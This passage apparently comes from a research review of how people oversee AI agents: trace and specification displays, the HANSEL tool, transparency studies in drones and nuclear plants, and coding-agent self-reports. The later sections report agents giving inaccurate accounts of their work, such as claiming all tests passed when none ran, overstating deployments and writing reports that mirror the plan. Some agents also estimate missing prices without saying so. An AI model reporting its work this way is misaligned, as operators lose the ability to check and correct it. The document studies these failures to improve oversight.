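Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first watched twelve employees of a large technology firm, all familiar with agents, use an unmodified version of Magentic-UI. The participants ran three tasks at the same time and could step in whenever they liked. The researchers counted how often the person and the agent together got a wrong result, excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults.

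| Task | Attempts counted | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to the basket | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Compare aquarium passes with day tickets | 12 | 10 |

In the one failure with the pizza, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read the trace, which listed three items as added, and believed it, although the basket visible in the browser held only two.

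The recipe failures were harder to see. In most of them, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetiser section, although its heading was on the screen. The trace was accurate, but it listed only the actions the agent took, so it could not show the missing scroll.

In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer, and they disagreed about whether to use the average, maximum or weekend price. Only two people noticed the assumption that the family lived outside Washington state, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

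Many participants checked the final result and opened the trace only if something looked wrong. This is efficient, but it gives them no reason to check the trace when the agent has made a plausible guess. Others noticed a warning sign but didn't act on it. One saw that the agent wasn't on the official website and felt this defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway. Nine of the 12 complained that the text, plans or screenshots were too long or repetitive, and eight wanted to leave the agent running and come back later.

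Everyone in this study used the same display, so it can't show that a different one would have worked better. The twelve participants ran three tasks at once in an hour, which gave them less time for each task than they might take at home. The study does show that a complete and accessible trace isn't enough, even for people who know how agents work.

### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

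For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays and tested them with 12 employees, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. One was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. Another, the citation display, was a paragraph justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. The third, the specification, listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with little about the order of events. The full trace stayed available beside all three.

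The researchers made the displays by hand to test the designs before anyone wrote software to generate them. Participants imagined they had come back to a finished task and judged whether its answer was correct. They could also choose "insufficient information", which was the correct choice for some tasks.

| Display | Wrong answers detected | Correct answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
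| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages in the first column come from small counts: 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. If the judgements are independent, the 95 percent intervals for the flowchart (22 to 59 percent) and the specification (45 to 81 percent) overlap. Each display also had its own tasks, and the specification may have had easier ones. People spent more than two minutes longer with the specification, which might account for some of the gain. The ranking is a good reason to investigate specifications further, but it doesn't establish that they work better than the other displays.

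Participants' average preferences followed the same order as the detection rates, with the specification first and the flowchart last, though individual rankings varied widely. Participants liked Magentic-UI's full trace even less than the flowchart. But the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they helped with checking put the full trace first, mainly because it was detailed.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

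When people in the second study accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave was that the agent had approached the task sensibly. Half of them gave this reason at least once. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

Correct and incorrect runs usually follow the same steps. For example, to compare an aquarium's passes with its day tickets, an agent should open the aquarium's website, find the prices, multiply by the number of visits and compare the totals. An agent that guesses the child's price goes through the same steps. A flowchart of its run would have the same boxes as a flowchart of a run that found the price, and the error would be inside one of them.

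A little probability shows how weak this evidence is. Suppose that 60 percent of an agent's answers are right, and that the process looks reasonable in 95 percent of the runs with right answers and 85 percent of those with wrong ones. Someone who sees a reasonable process should then put the chance of a right answer at

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85) ≈ 0.63

which is barely above where she started. Now suppose that a line reading "price not found, estimated" would appear in 5 percent of the right runs and 40 percent of the wrong ones. By the same formula, seeing it should bring her down to 16 percent. These figures are invented, but the same lesson holds whenever the process looks nearly as good in bad runs as in good ones. A display should give its most prominent place to whatever differs between them.

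Supporting evidence can mislead in a similar way. Four participants accepted wrong answers because the display offered evidence for those answers, and several looked at only some of the screenshots behind a claim. In the third study, people often rechecked the arithmetic or compared the text with a screenshot, and missed an error elsewhere. These checks are appealing because they have clear answers, but checking the arithmetic in the aquarium run would find no mistake.

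Some participants still caught errors by following the process, including one who saw that the agent had skipped a required check of whether a reviewer had children. People also felt lost without the process. They opened the full trace eight times while using the specification, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation display. One said the context was "very torn apart".

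### What a list of requirements and assumptions adds

The specification has two lists, one of requirements and one of assumptions. The requirements are conditions that follow from the request, so software could write them down before the run starts: two adults and two children, four visits within a year, prices from the aquarium itself. The assumptions are choices the agent made during the run that affect the answer and would have been hard to list beforehand. For the parent, they would include the $25 youth ticket and the family's residence outside Washington.

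A list of assumptions gives a missing fact its own line, such as "Youth price not found, estimated at $25", which the parent can see and question. A list of steps can only contain what happened, so the participants with the recipe task had nothing to notice. A list of assumptions should also usually be much shorter, because it grows with the number of conditions and choices in a task rather than the number of steps.

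Half of the participants in the second study praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. One participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent could not find, whereas the other displays gave an unjustified impression of confidence.

This approach depends on somebody writing the list correctly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based theirs on the agent's trace even where the trace was wrong, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met would appear as met. In the pizza example, the parent would see a tick beside all three items. Relying on the trace was a fair choice, since software that worked from the same trace would probably make the same mistake, but it means the display would miss such errors.

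Current software can do some of the checking. AgentGUI includes an automated manager that breaks a task into criteria, looks for evidence in the transcript and the agent's files, and judges whether each one was met. In a test with 15 files to produce, one audit raised the completion rate of one small model from 44 to 78 percent. But the test checked only that the files existed, and a missing file is much easier to spot than a price with no source.

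### The combined display

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether the agent had, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Users could click on a requirement or an assumption to go to the matching text and screenshot, with the relevant part highlighted.

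Twelve new participants, again employees of a large technology firm with some experience of agents, each judged eight finished runs, four with the new display and four with an ordinary trace like Magentic-UI's. The agent's answer was wrong in half of the runs. Everyone saw all the tasks, and the displays were balanced across them, so the comparison was fairer than in the second study. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes for each task.

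Accuracy was 73 percent (35 of 48 judgements) with the ordinary trace and 77 percent (37 of 48) with the new display. The standardised gain, which is the difference divided by the typical spread of scores, was 0.18, with a 95 percent interval from −0.52 to 0.94. This result is compatible with a large improvement, no change, or a moderate loss in accuracy.

The published averages imply that people detected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra judgements therefore came from correct answers, two of which people had wrongly rejected when using the ordinary trace. The new display had no measured benefit for noticing that an agent had gone wrong. People who did detect a wrong answer were faster with the new display, at 230 seconds compared with 271, though the interval for that difference also includes zero.

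Participants' confidence, which they rated from 1 to 7 after each judgement, changed more, and for the worse. The numbers of judgements in the table are derived from the same averages.

| Judgement | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Detected a wrong answer | 3.54 (13 judgements) | 4.23 (13) |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 (11) | 4.82 (11) |
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 (22) | 4.71 (24) |

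With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were on average 1.4 points less sure than people who accepted a correct one. With the new display, people were slightly surer of the wrong answers they accepted than of the correct ones. If this is real, it matters a good deal, because an operator who is sure of a wrong answer will go ahead with a purchase that an operator with doubts might recheck or put off.

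The rise in confidence when people missed an error may not be real. Its standardised effect is 0.85, but the interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, and there were only 11 such judgements with each display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the rise comes from the green ticks, which are conspicuous and reassuring even when wrong. This explanation is plausible and easy to test by removing the ticks.

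They also point out that many participants redid the task in their own browser, which may have evened out the results. An operator at home has less reason to do this, as several participants said, and one remarked that they could "shut [their] brain off" when using such systems. The ordinary trace would probably work less well at home. The new display might decline less because it takes less effort to use, or more if people only glance at the ticks.

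### Checking on the page itself

Unlike all of these displays, HANSEL gives the user the web pages the agent relied on, as live pages she can click and search. Zhang and colleagues restore each page to the state in which the agent used it, with the same filters and search terms, and highlight the relevant parts in red. In one of their examples, an agent looking for a flat in Detroit searched in nearby Highland Park. The user can see the wrong place name in the search box, change it, and get the right result without starting again.

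A language model chooses which pages to show. Across the 96 runs, it cut 497 pages to 227. It kept 86 percent of the 211 pages that the researchers had marked as relevant, leaving out 29, and about 80 percent of the pages it kept were relevant. Some of its highlights were wrong, in a few cases because they presented the model's own reasoning as something on the page.

Fourteen people from a research university did eight tasks, half with HANSEL and half with an ordinary chat display that showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both displays let them see the list of steps. Half of the participants were from computing or engineering, most of the rest were from fields such as business and law, and eight had never used an AI product's agent mode, so the group was closer to ordinary users than the technology workers in the other studies. Four of the agent's eight answers were wrong,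 and participants had to submit a correct answer, fixing the agent's if necessary.

They were clearly faster with HANSEL and rated the effort lower. Tasks that ended in a correct answer took an average of 130 seconds, compared with 168 with the chat display. Screen recordings suggest this was because people using the chat display went back and forth between the answer and their own browser, and some repeated the agent's searches one by one. They reached half of their correct answers in HANSEL without leaving it, compared with only two of 42 in the chat display.

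People gave 46 correct answers out of 56 with HANSEL (82 percent) and 42 out of 56 without it (75 percent). When the agent's answer was wrong, people ended up with the right one 19 times out of 28 with HANSEL and 17 times without. The difference was not statistically significant. HANSEL was estimated to double the odds of success, with an interval from about half to more than seven times the odds without it. A valuable effect is possible, but the evidence is too weak to base a product design on it.

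Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7, a much firmer result than the one for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues didn't report confidence separately for people who were wrong, so the increase can't confirm the worrying pattern in the study of the combined display. They did find that, as before, some participants relied on the process seeming reasonable. On the live page, these participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct.

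HANSEL's page selection could also hide the aquarium error. Zhang and colleagues excluded failed attempts from their definition of evidence and told the model to discard abandoned plans. This removes clutter for most answers, but when an agent searches for a youth price, fails and then guesses, the failed search is the only visible clue. Zhang and colleagues argue that gaps will show up because an unsupported answer has no pages behind it, citing an agent that named a bar near a museum in Philadelphia from memory. That works when the whole answer lacks support. A comparison with four real prices and one invented one would still have several pages of good evidence, and the user would have to notice that one price was missing from them.

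### From finished runs to running agents

All the studies here that compared displays used finished runs. Only the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people supervise agents as they worked, and it tested a single display. Applying the other studies' results to live supervision is therefore an inference. Live displays have been tested mostly with pilots and operators of uncrewed vehicles.

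The inference is weak in some respects. Participants were told to check, which the parent is not, and in HANSEL's study a researcher was watching them. They were looking at the display from the start, so it didn't have to attract their attention. The parent would look at a list of assumptions in a hidden browser tab no more often than at any other panel there. The list also keeps changing during a run. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose a specification that stays on the screen and updates as the agent works, but most of its requirements would have question marks early on, and the parent might learn to ignore them.

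A live run closely resembles these experiments at one point, when the agent stops before paying for the passes. By then it has made its assumptions, the screen has stopped changing, and the parent can take as long as she likes. If she reads "youth price estimated at $25" then, she can still look up the price before spending anything.

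## How much detail the display should give

When the agent stops before paying for the passes, its display could give the parent one line, a short explanation or the full trace. Researchers who design displays for drones, military robots and nuclear plants have tested similar choices since about 2014. They vary the display's transparency, which is how much it shows the operator about what a system is doing, why, and what will happen next.

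### What, why and what next

About half of these experiments use a framework from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out what a display would have to show to support each of Endsley's three parts of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, the chance of success and how uncertain the forecast is.

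Here is how the three levels might read when the agent pauses before buying the passes.

| Level | What the parent would read |
|---|---|
| 1. What | I am about to buy annual passes for your family for $370. |
| 2. Why | Day tickets for four visits would cost about $380. I could not find the price for a five-year-old, so I guessed $25. I assumed you live outside Washington state. |
| 3. What next | If I guessed right, you will save $10. If the child's ticket costs less than $22.50, the passes are the worse deal. I do not know whether you can return them. |

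She would learn nothing about the guess from Level 1 alone. The sentence about the $22.50 is probably the most useful because it shows her which fact to check and what would change the decision.

The levels don't have to appear together. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. The boundaries between levels are also loose. In Chen and colleagues' example of a military robot, missing information belongs to level 2 and uncertainty about the outcome to level 3. A guessed price involves both. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, complain that designers have put the same content at different levels, sometimes within one display. That makes it hard to say which level produced a benefit.

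The model is meant to help people trust a system the right amount, which often means trusting it less. If the parent learns that the agent guessed a price, for example, they should trust its answer less. Experimenters therefore try to count separately how often people accept the system's advice when it is right and how often they reject it when it is wrong.

### Drones, robots and a convoy in fog

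In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), college students defended a simulated military base with uncrewed vehicles. A planning agent suggested which vehicles to send and by what routes, and the student chose which plan to use. One version of the display showed the basic plan, another added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest also added forecasts and their uncertainty.

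Students did best with the fullest version. They were better at accepting good recommendations and at rejecting bad ones. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) reports that this took them no extra time or effort. This is the best result in the field for someone in the parent's position because the students also had to judge a proposal before anything happened.

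The fullest display had added forecasts and uncertainty together, so Kimberly Stowers and colleagues separated them in a follow-up. They compared a display of plans and reasoning with one that added forecasts and another that added both forecasts and uncertainty. Performance was again highest with the most information, but this time people took longer to respond. Some of the delay might be due to a new layout, which moved much of the explanation from the map to text and sliding scales below it. In tests of an interface built on the same model, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) found that showing uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable, even as performance improved.

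Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people monitored a robot carrying supplies for an infantry squad while also watching for threats. They understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next state better when the display included forecasts. The effects were small, accounting for about 6 or 7 percent of the variation in scores. Showing uncertainty as well did not improve scores further.

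One extra detail can undo the benefit of an explanation. In a simulation, an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes for a convoy. Some participants saw only the recommendation, others also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third group saw the reason and the age of the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". Seeing the reason made people less complacent and improved their choices, but those who also saw the age did about as badly as those who saw no reason. An hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret because the fog may have cleared or spread.

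In that experiment, people knew little about the alternative route. When the researchers repeated it and gave people information about both routes, the explanations didn't help anyone much, and they seemed to hurt people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. An explanation is probably most useful when it adds something the operator can't already see. The parent can see the total in her basket, so a sentence restating it would waste her time.

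### Nuclear crews and the separate screen

Most of these participants were students. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator, with good results in the first two.

The automation in those two experiments worked on individual parts of the plant. The displays showed its activity next to the equipment it was controlling, and some conditions added spoken messages. Crews responded faster to faults, detected more deviations and found the work less demanding. In the second experiment, operators rated their awareness higher when the messages named the failed equipment and explained why it had failed, but not when they only named it.

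In the third experiment, an agent ran procedures for the whole plant, and the crew monitored it and stepped in when it was interrupted. Extra screens showed which step the agent was on, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. An AI agent's trace contains much the same information. Crews with the extra screens did not report better awareness or lower workload, and they did not complete the task any better. They also detected fewer deviations in the plant and did less checking.

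One explanation is that the crew had to follow the agent and the plant at the same time, and the new screens drew attention away from the plant. But the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and where the information appeared, so we can't tell which change was responsible. Skraaning and Jamieson sensibly advise caution in extending the principle to agents. For the aquarium, the safer choice is to print "guessed" beside the child's ticket price on the page where the parent approves the purchase, rather than in a separate panel.

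### What the reviews conclude

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched two decades of research and found 17 experimental papers that met their criteria. They grouped them by what the participants had to do.

| Participant's job | Papers | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the system's proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions, no added workload, mixed effects on speed |
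| Supervise and step in | 5 | Mostly better awareness and performance, often with less workload; no gain in the third nuclear experiment or a robot-steering study |
| Watch only | 6 | Unclear, as few measured performance |

An operator deciding whether to approve a purchase belongs in the first row, and an operator watching a live view is closer to the last. There is therefore a stronger case for showing more detail when the agent pauses for approval than while it is working.

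Only nine of the papers measured situation awareness, and results were split between improvement and no effect. Two found that workload increased. In one of these, people supervising a robot had more text to read and rated the task as more physically demanding. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176, and van de Merwe and colleagues urge caution about the smaller studies. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, a later experiment by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, had 34 ship navigators interpret an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that the experiment found effects on awareness and performance but not on workload.

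Statistical summaries of the research disagree about how much transparency helps. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) pooled earlier experiments in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that they found a large benefit to accuracy and a medium one to speed. But Rajabiyazdi, at the University of Toronto, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This doesn't rule out an effect, but it suggests that a particular display may not bring the large average benefit that Sargent and colleagues found. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the three-level model specifically and judged the evidence too inconsistent to validate it.

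Sargent and colleagues also found that transparency made people depend on automation more. This can raise accuracy without helping people catch mistakes. In the first experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), a program recommended one of two vehicles for each mission and was right 80 percent of the time. Students accepted its good advice 88 percent of the time with a sparse display and 92 percent with a detailed one, which is about three more correct decisions over 100 missions. If the detailed display had also cut the share of bad advice they rejected from 70 to 60 percent (invented figures), they would have missed two more of the program's 20 errors, but their overall accuracy would still have risen.

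The actual rejection rate was also lower with the detailed display, but not significantly. The students' bias towards agreeing did change reliably. Overall accuracy becomes a worse measure of oversight as the agent becomes more reliable, because if the agent is right 95 percent of the time, an operator who approves everything will be too. A company that tests whether a display helps users notice errors should report how often they reject bad answers separately from overall accuracy.

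### The price of reading

Extra detail takes time to read, which can be weighed against the money the detail might save. The parent earlier valued her time at $2 for six minutes, or a little over half a cent a second. If she reads four words a second, the 72 words in the table of levels take her 18 seconds, or 10 cents' worth of time. If one run in 20 contains the $10 mistake and reading gives her an even chance of catching it, the text saves her 25 cents on average, which justifies an 18-second check but not a six-minute one.

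If the mistake occurs in only one run in 200, the expected saving falls to 2.5 cents and the full text is no longer worth reading. The single sentence "I could not find the price for a five-year-old, so I guessed $25" is still worth reading, because its 13 words cost her less than 2 cents to read, assuming they give her the same even chance of catching the mistake. So as an agent gets better, its display should get shorter, and the choice of which sentence to keep matters more. These figures also depend on her reading the text only once. If the agent shows her an explanation at each of twenty steps, reading them all costs twenty times as much and gives her much the same protection.

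Showing too little can do far more harm than wasting time. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing assumed that pilots would never need to intervene, so it left the software out of the crew manual and provided no cockpit display of when it was active. On two flights, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots struggled against a system they couldn't understand until the planes crashed.

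Yet the electronic stability control in cars also works out of sight, and Skraaning and colleagues credit it with saving thousands of lives a year. Drivers don't need to know when it acts, because they have nothing to correct. An agent's retries and page loads can stay hidden for the same reason, but the display should show the guessed price because the parent may be the only person who can correct it.

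### Leaving the details for people to open

A common compromise is to show an overview and let people open the details when they want them. In theory, people should read information more carefully when they ask for it than when it appears automatically. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students.

Each student chose vehicles for 150 missions. The display was sparse for 50 missions and detailed for another 50, and the student could choose either version for the rest. The sparse version showed how much weight the program gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. The detailed version also showed how each vehicle scored and which conditions, such as rain, the program had taken into account.

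When students could choose, they asked for the detail on 41 percent of missions, although it appeared immediately and carried no penalty. Thirty-three of the 161 students never asked for it. Choosing did not improve accuracy over a fixed display, and in the first experiment students rated the workload higher when they had to choose.

In that experiment, participants also rated each mission's difficulty beforehand. The missions for which they chose the detailed display had an average rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the rest. Choosing detail by expected difficulty is sensible, but it offers little protection from a silent error. A comparison with a guessed price looks exactly as easy as one with a real price, so the parent has no reason to open the details. The overview itself therefore needs to show that the price is a guess.

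The way the errors appeared may also have contributed to the disappointing result. When the program overlooked the rain, the detailed display lacked a rain symbol, and students had to notice that it was missing. More detail of this kind may just give people more to agree with. A line reading "rain not considered" would have been a fairer test of whether detail helps people find mistakes.

Letting people request details seems better than making them step through everything. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who could request information decided faster, and had more trust in the system, than people who had to go through all of it in a fixed order. Accuracy was similar either way.

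These students were not experts in military vehicles, and neither were the participants in 12 of the 17 papers that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed. But Tatasciore's students still differed from ordinary users. They had 45 minutes of instruction and 20 practice missions before they started, and they could earn a bonus for good decisions. After each mission, they also learned whether the program's advice had been right. The parent has had no training, and she may never find out that the agent was wrong.

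### More detail when more is at stake

The display could instead adjust the amount of detail automatically. It might show one line for a search, all three levels before a $370 payment, and links to the sources before any action the parent can't undo.

Letting the operator choose the level of detail doesn't look promising. In the first experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, a red or blue label marked each mission as high or low risk, and a mistake on a high-risk mission cost the student more of the bonus. Students chose the detailed display on 40 percent of high-risk missions and 37 percent of low-risk ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The bonus was only a few dollars, which may have been too little to change their habits. In an earlier study of a similar task, higher stakes did lead people to check more and reject more bad advice. Neither result shows how people respond when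 the software adds the detail automatically, as a product would need to do.

Such a product would also have to carry information forward. When the agent guesses the child's price, nothing is at stake yet, so a display that judges each step separately would not make the guess prominent. The parent needs to see the guess several steps later, when the agent is about to spend money based on it.

### Words, ranges and percentages

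Plain wording matters most at level 3, because people are bad at interpreting uncertainty. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, while the same change written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks fivefold. They say the literature is far from clear, but conclude that designers should consider ranges instead of numerical probabilities, and that pictures are easier to compare than numbers.

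In the aquarium example, a price range works well because the parent can check "The child's ticket probably costs between $18 and $28", whereas "I am 80 percent sure the passes are cheaper" gives them nothing to check. The agent can also use the range to work out that the day tickets would cost between $352 and $392 in total, so the $370 passes could be either the better or the worse deal.

In a study of bets on basketball games, ordinary people sometimes chose better with verbal descriptions of the odds than with numbers. Research on explaining medical risks to patients supports conveying the gist over the exact figures. Extra detail may not help even when simpler cues do. In air traffic control, colours and symbols for uncertainty helped, but adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve accuracy.

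There is less evidence on plain-language messages from the agents themselves. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe experiments in which a drone sent its operator messages such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path", and operators reported better awareness and less workload. But the messages also told them what the drone could still do, so the benefit may have come from the information rather than the wording. In the robot-steering study, adding "in order to avoid a collision" to a message that already gave the obstacle and the turn made no difference to awareness. The added words were plain, but most people could have worked out the reason for the turn without them.

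## Summaries that agents write about their own work

Operators read the agent's self-report more often than any other plain-language message. After the aquarium run, the parent might get: "I compared day tickets with annual passes for four visits. The passes were cheaper, so I bought them for $370." This report is short and clear, but it omits the agent's guess.

An agent's report on its own work gives users no independent check, because the agent that did the work also wrote the report. If the agent has forgotten that $25 was a guess, the same mistake will affect both the purchase and the report. A pilot, by contrast, can check the autopilot against the altimeter because the autopilot has no part in producing the reading.

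*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out that theories of trust in automation have always assumed that a designer decides what the operator sees. The paper compares what agents wrote about their work with what they did in 5,851 real coding sessions.

### Plan, log and report

The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' work with coding agents, and contain 355,942 actions. Each session can leave three records. The agent writes two of them: the plan, written before or during the work, and the self-report, which is its last message. The third is the action log, which is not the agent's own account.

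To compare them, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted every planned step, logged action and claim in a report into one of six types. The main ones are READ (looking at files), WRITE (changing them), EXECUTE (running a command or a test) and NETWORK (fetching something from the internet). Each session then yields three sequences, the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R*, and they calculated three measures from these:

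- Omission = 1 − (number of actions in *L* that some claim in *R* matches) / |*L*|
- Divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|
- Repair = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

The vertical bars stand for the number of steps in a sequence. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Omission is the share of the work that the report leaves out, and divergence is the share of the plan that the agent did not carry out in order. Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the work.

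Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run a test. It reads the file, changes it twice, downloads something and stops without running the test. Then it reports that it read the file, changed it and ran the test.

| Record | Steps |
|---|---|
| Plan | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE |
| Log | READ, WRITE, WRITE, NETWORK |
| Report | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE |

The plan and the log share the steps READ and WRITE, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. All three steps in the report match the plan, but only two match the log, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3. Two of the four logged actions match a claim in the report, so omission is 1/2. The developer would not learn about the download and would wrongly believe that the test had run.

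### Why leaving things out is no fault in itself

On average, the reports mentioned 9.4 percent of the actions in the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model each report without the log and asked it to list the agent's actions. They scored each list with F1, a measure that is high only if the list is both correct and complete. The average score was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

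Both figures mostly reflect how short the reports were. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report had four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so four claims could cover at most 7 percent of the log. Even if all four claims were correct, the report's F1 score would be 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13, which is about the same as the study's median of 0.14.

A report that mentioned all 59 actions would repeat the log, and most of a log is clutter. The omission formula also gives a scroll the same weight as a payment. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in the others, so a company would learn little about its product from this number alone. It needs to know whether the report leaves out anything the operator would have acted on.

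Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, 2026) came closer to measuring that. They ran an agent on 37 programming tasks and stopped it at four points in each. At each stop, a language model wrote questions about the state of the work, such as what had failed or what risks remained, and another model run tried to answer them from one set of records at a time.

| What the reader had | Questions answered correctly |
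|---|---|
| The agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal window | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

The gap was about as large, at 36 points, for questions that two models independently judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions. The gap also remained when the work succeeded. In one task, the agent noticed that changing a password could crash a website for some users instead of logging them out, but a reader could not have learned from its reports when this would happen.

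These readers were language models, not people, and the questions came from the full record, which gives that record an advantage, but the pattern of failures is still useful. Two human annotators found that 55 to 59 percent of the missing facts were mentioned in the report, but without enough detail to answer the question. For the parent, "I worked out the child's ticket price" would be a mention of this kind. Adding another bare mention made no difference, whereas adding the evidence raised the score by about 19 points.

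When Xu and colleagues asked a copy of the agent the questions, it answered 93.6 percent correctly. So the agent could usually have told the supervisor what was missing, if the supervisor had known to ask. After every run, a product could ask the agent on the operator's behalf what it failed to find, what it assumed, and what it did differently from what the operator asked. Xu and colleagues tried something similar by telling a model to add a summary covering the kinds of fact that reports usually left out. With this targeted summary, readers recovered 60 percent of the facts they could not have inferred, compared with 3 percent with an ordinary added summary, but the targeted summary was more than three times as long. When the two were about the same length, readers recovered 11 percent with the targeted one.

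### When the agent departs from its plan

Agents in the SWE-chat sessions abandoned 27.7 percent of their planned steps on average. Abandoning steps does not by itself mean that something went wrong, because an agent may have good reason to change its plan after reading the code. Departing from the plan did not predict whether a developer later had to change the agent's work.

An agent's report resembled the log when the agent had followed its plan, but looked more like the plan when the agent had diverged from it. Each additional 0.1 of divergence was associated with about 0.08 more repair, and controlling for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed this.

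Part of that relationship follows from the formulas. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so any part of a report that fits the plan must also fit the log, and repair cannot be positive. At high divergence, repair could be positive or negative, so its rise to positive values there is the real finding. Repair is also a coarse measure, because with four claims in a report the scores move in steps of a quarter. Repair was positive in 38.7 percent of sessions, but in 73.1 percent when similarity was calculated another way. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than how common it is.

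Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich avoid inferring intent from it. A model may have learned to write tidy accounts, or it may use the plan as an outline when it summarises. Either way, the agent's summary is least useful as a guide to the work when the agent has done something the operator didn't expect.

### Claims that nothing in the log supports

About a third of the claims in the reports were about outcomes, such as "all tests pass" or "the bug is fixed". In one session, the agent claimed that all tests passed, but none of the 12 actions in the log ran the tests. The agent had read files and searched the text of the tests. In another session, the agent reported uploading its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the last command in the log only displays the status of the changes.

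Claims like these do more harm than omissions. An operator who reads nothing about the tests may ask about them, but one who reads that they all passed has no reason to ask. In the aquarium example, a parent who reads "The passes were cheaper" will assume the agent compared real prices.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to count unsupported claims by having a language model compare claims with the log, but the attempt failed. They judged 99 of the claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model considered 67 percent of these claims supported, compared with 36 percent for the human reader. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely, was only 0.185. The model accepted 37 claims that the human reader rejected and rejected seven that the human reader accepted, so its overall count of 35.3 percent of claims unsupported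 is probably too low. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich published that figure but drew no conclusions from it.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) provide a more reliable count in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. One researcher compared 435 reports with the records behind them, and a second verified the judgements. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24 percent of the reports, and three or more in 13 percent. These reports also came from SWE-chat, so the study measures the same population better but does not independently confirm the earlier count.

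They also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after users challenged them. In 69.3 percent of these, the agent had overstated what it had achieved. Usually it had done real work, but the work didn't show that the claim was true. One agent reported that a repaired service was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that had tested the old version. An agent could mislead the parent in the same way by finding last year's confirmation email and reporting that this year's passes had arrived. After a challenge, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's recorded working time, though half the cases took under six minutes.

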